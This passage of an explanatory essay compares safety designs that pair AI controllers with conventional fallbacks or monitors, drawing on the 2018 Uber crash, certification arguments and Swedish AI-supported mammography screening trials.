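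The 99% is a judgement based on checking the design, and it has to cover the specification and sensors as well as the code. The result is also an average over a guard that never fails and a faulty one that may catch nothing.

Unequal roles also settle conflicts in advance, whereas equal partners need an arbitration rule. The safest rule described earlier, stopping whenever the outputs differ, does not work for an aircraft in flight. A poor rule can be fatal, as in a case Bloomfield and Rushby recount from Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car had cameras, radars and a laser scanner, each with its own classifier, and software chose among their answers by a fixed priority. Over the last 5.6 seconds, the chosen label switched several times between vehicle and other, then changed to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. The sensors had detected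 her for several seconds, but the software never established her path. A simple brake that reacted to any object ahead would not have needed to classify her.

Unequal roles also make learning easier. After engineers retrain one member of an equal pair, they have to collect new evidence about how often the two fail together, whereas retraining the AI controller at the tank leaves the verified controller, the monitor and the argument about the pipe unchanged. Nesti and colleagues count this among the benefits of their design, because engineers could fine-tune a network on the real machine while the fallback protects it. Only the AI controller improves, however, and the fallback should not change without fresh verification.

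### The case for equal roles

An unequal partnership looks easy in the tank example because an overflow is simple to define and shutting the inlet is always safe. In driving, danger is harder to define and no single action is always safe. Bloomfield and Rushby are torn between guards without machine learning, which may intervene crudely and too often, and guards with it, which engineers cannot fully verify.

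An overly cautious fallback can cancel its own benefit. For example, an AI driver might crash once in 100,000 hours without an emergency brake. The brake prevents all of those crashes but also triggers needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one needless stop in 100 leads to a collision from behind. Those collisions also happen once in 100,000 hours, so the brake doesn't reduce the crash rate. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the AI driver must sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre to avoid setting off the brake. Wheatman and colleagues point to earlier Simplex designs that stayed with the simple controller until a person reset them, which loses the AI controller's advantage for longer than necessary.

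A simple fallback may also cover only part of the task. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A fallback for junctions has to recognise crossing traffic, and perhaps signals and pedestrians, which takes machine learning. That makes it as hard to verify as the system it guards, which removes the reason for letting it overrule that system.

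Finally, the conventional system can be wrong. In the steam condenser of Song and colleagues' benchmark, the conventional controller was the weaker one, so switching to it from an AI controller would have made that plant less safe. Simplex calls for a verified fallback, which this controller never was, but that requirement helps only when somebody can verify one. An ordinary Simplex monitor also gives engineers little reason to look for the fallback's mistakes, whereas a comparator sends them every disagreement, whichever side caused it. Engineers using Simplex could get some of this benefit by logging both outputs, as in shadow mode.

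Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several specialised guards instead of one. In city traffic, a forward radar could trigger the brakes, while on a motorway, cameras that look further ahead could reduce the speed. A verified detector would recognise the situation and select the guard. Each guard could act less abruptly because it has fewer situations to cover, though the detector is one more part that can fail.

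They also describe a design that allows both kinds of relationship. Nuclear plants usually have three layers: a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to the highest standard. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. In a car, the first two layers could be different AI systems, with a simple emergency brake as the third. If the main system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the brake would slam on at the last moment. The second AI system, which treats the object as an unknown obstruction, could have changed lanes earlier.

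A same-task pair could fill those upper layers. Say the main system would lead the car into an emergency stop once in 1,000 hours. If its partner prevents 90% of these stops, the brake acts once in 10,000 hours. If the two make so many of the same errors that the partner prevents only half, the brake acts once in 2,000 hours. Shared errors make the ride less comfortable, but the safety claim doesn't depend on the partner, so engineers need only modest evidence about how often the two fail together.

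### What certification asks for

To certify an unequal design, engineers must show that the fallback can recover from every state in which the monitor leaves the AI system in charge, that the monitor switches in time, and that the AI system cannot disable it. Most of this is conventional engineering, and it makes later testing more informative. By itself, a test of n hours without a failure gives only about even odds of another n hours without one. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, the same test makes another 10n failure-free hours likely. A test of 10,000 hours could then support 100,000 hours of operation, perhaps the first year of a small fleet, and that year's record would help justify the next.

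Certifying an AI system and a conventional system as equal partners requires evidence either that each is good enough alone or that they rarely fail together. Nobody can supply the first kind of evidence for an AI system at the highest safety levels. Like Butler and Finelli, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that failures are fully independent, but they think modest confidence in independence is possible. Equal partners are therefore easier to justify where one failure in about a thousand demands is acceptable than in airliner controls.

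Treating the two systems as equal partners has smaller drawbacks where a safe state exists, as at the pedestrian crossing. If the pair stops the cars whenever they disagree, it cannot be more dangerous than the safer of the two systems, so engineers could certify only the conventional system and make no safety claims about the AI system.

Recent guidance leans towards unequal roles. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, compare documents from nuclear power, aviation and space. They find five common requirements:

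- a validated reference that makes the final decision;
- an independent check on every consequential action while the system runs;
- explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty;
- a person who can override the system;
- documentation of the system's whole life.

A same-task pair could meet the first requirement only if the conventional system were the reference, and then the two would not be equal. The abstract of *GURU* states that guidance "now requires this pattern", which is too strong. The guidance includes an American nuclear regulator's 2024 gap assessment, its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors, European and American aviation roadmaps, and a standard still in development. Grosvenor and colleagues concede that these do not form a single certification regime. They also built their own product on the same division of authority.

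The same principle holds in the first use of AI in managing American airspace, which the Federal Aviation Administration introduced in September 2026. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 concerns harm from systems that work as designed but meet situations they cannot handle. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) highlight its emphasis on defining a system's operating conditions, detecting when the system has left them and then triggering a safe fallback. They want a graded scheme for AI agents like those in aviation and the car industry. In many industries, engineers submit safety evidence as a *safety case*, a documented argument that they have dealt with each hazard. The National Academies committee notes that this argument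 depends on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered. For an equal pair, the safety case would also have to cover how often the two systems fail together in each of those environments.

### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening has long used something close to equal partners. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Nobody can write a simple, verified program that recognises cancer, so there is no trusted fallback. A woman's result can wait while radiologists discuss a difficult case. A biopsy or the next two years usually show whether she had cancer, so researchers can measure how well the whole arrangement works.

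Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by about 44%, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

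The remaining cancers are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support would raise the rate by more than 20%, and the results showed that it did not.

Together with these figures, the detection percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. That is 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, though some might never have caused harm. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers in total, its 82 interval cancers would mean a detection rate of about 77%, so part of the gain from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from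 counting the extra cancers.

The AI system in this trial supported the radiologists rather than acting as an equal second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up roughly a tenth of the total. Radiologists saw the score for every examination. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without the AI system's marks on suspicious areas and then with them. They were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. For all other women, the AI system influenced only how many radiologists read the images and what they noticed.

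A radiologist who sees an AI system's score is no longer independent of that system. If the system overlooks a faint tumour and gives the scan a 3, no second radiologist reads it, and the low score may also reassure the first, who has read hundreds of harmless scans with low scores. In earlier studies of the same software, 10% to 13% of the cancers that screening had found scored below 10. The trial's results are evidence that any such losses were smaller than the gains, but they don't show how many cancers a radiologist would have found without seeing the score. The readings in the comparison group were not independent either, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment.

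Seeing another reader's opinion doesn't always make people less critical. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read 220 women's mammograms with a first reading by either an AI system or a colleague. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI system. Telling them who had made the first reading raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%.

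Even so, when the first reader had missed a cancer, the second radiologist found it only 20 of 52 times. Those cancers were probably harder to see, so this doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the first reading. But the readers' misses overlapped heavily. Both missed the cancer in about 9% of cases, compared with about 2% expected for independent readers with similar skills. Readings that started with the AI system were also less accurate overall, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI system raised more false alarms. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which may have made the radiologists more alert.

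Trainees may be easier to sway. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when trainee radiologists classified a scan correctly but received a wrong risk estimate from an AI system, they changed their patient recommendation to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to pairing AI and radiologists on the same task because an AI system read the scans as a third reader while the radiologists could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score sent a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI system detected 1.04 times as many cancers in the trial as two radiologists did, with a range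 of uncertainty from 1.00 to 1.09.

Blinding the radiologist to the AI system's result keeps the two readings separate, and using one radiologist per scan saves much of the reading work that the Swedish procedure saves. But disagreements between the two readings create extra work. At the threshold that Sossavi and colleagues chose, the AI system flagged 28.5% of healthy breasts, far too many for radiologists to discuss in a national programme. A higher threshold would reduce those discussions but miss some of the cancers that only the AI system had spotted.
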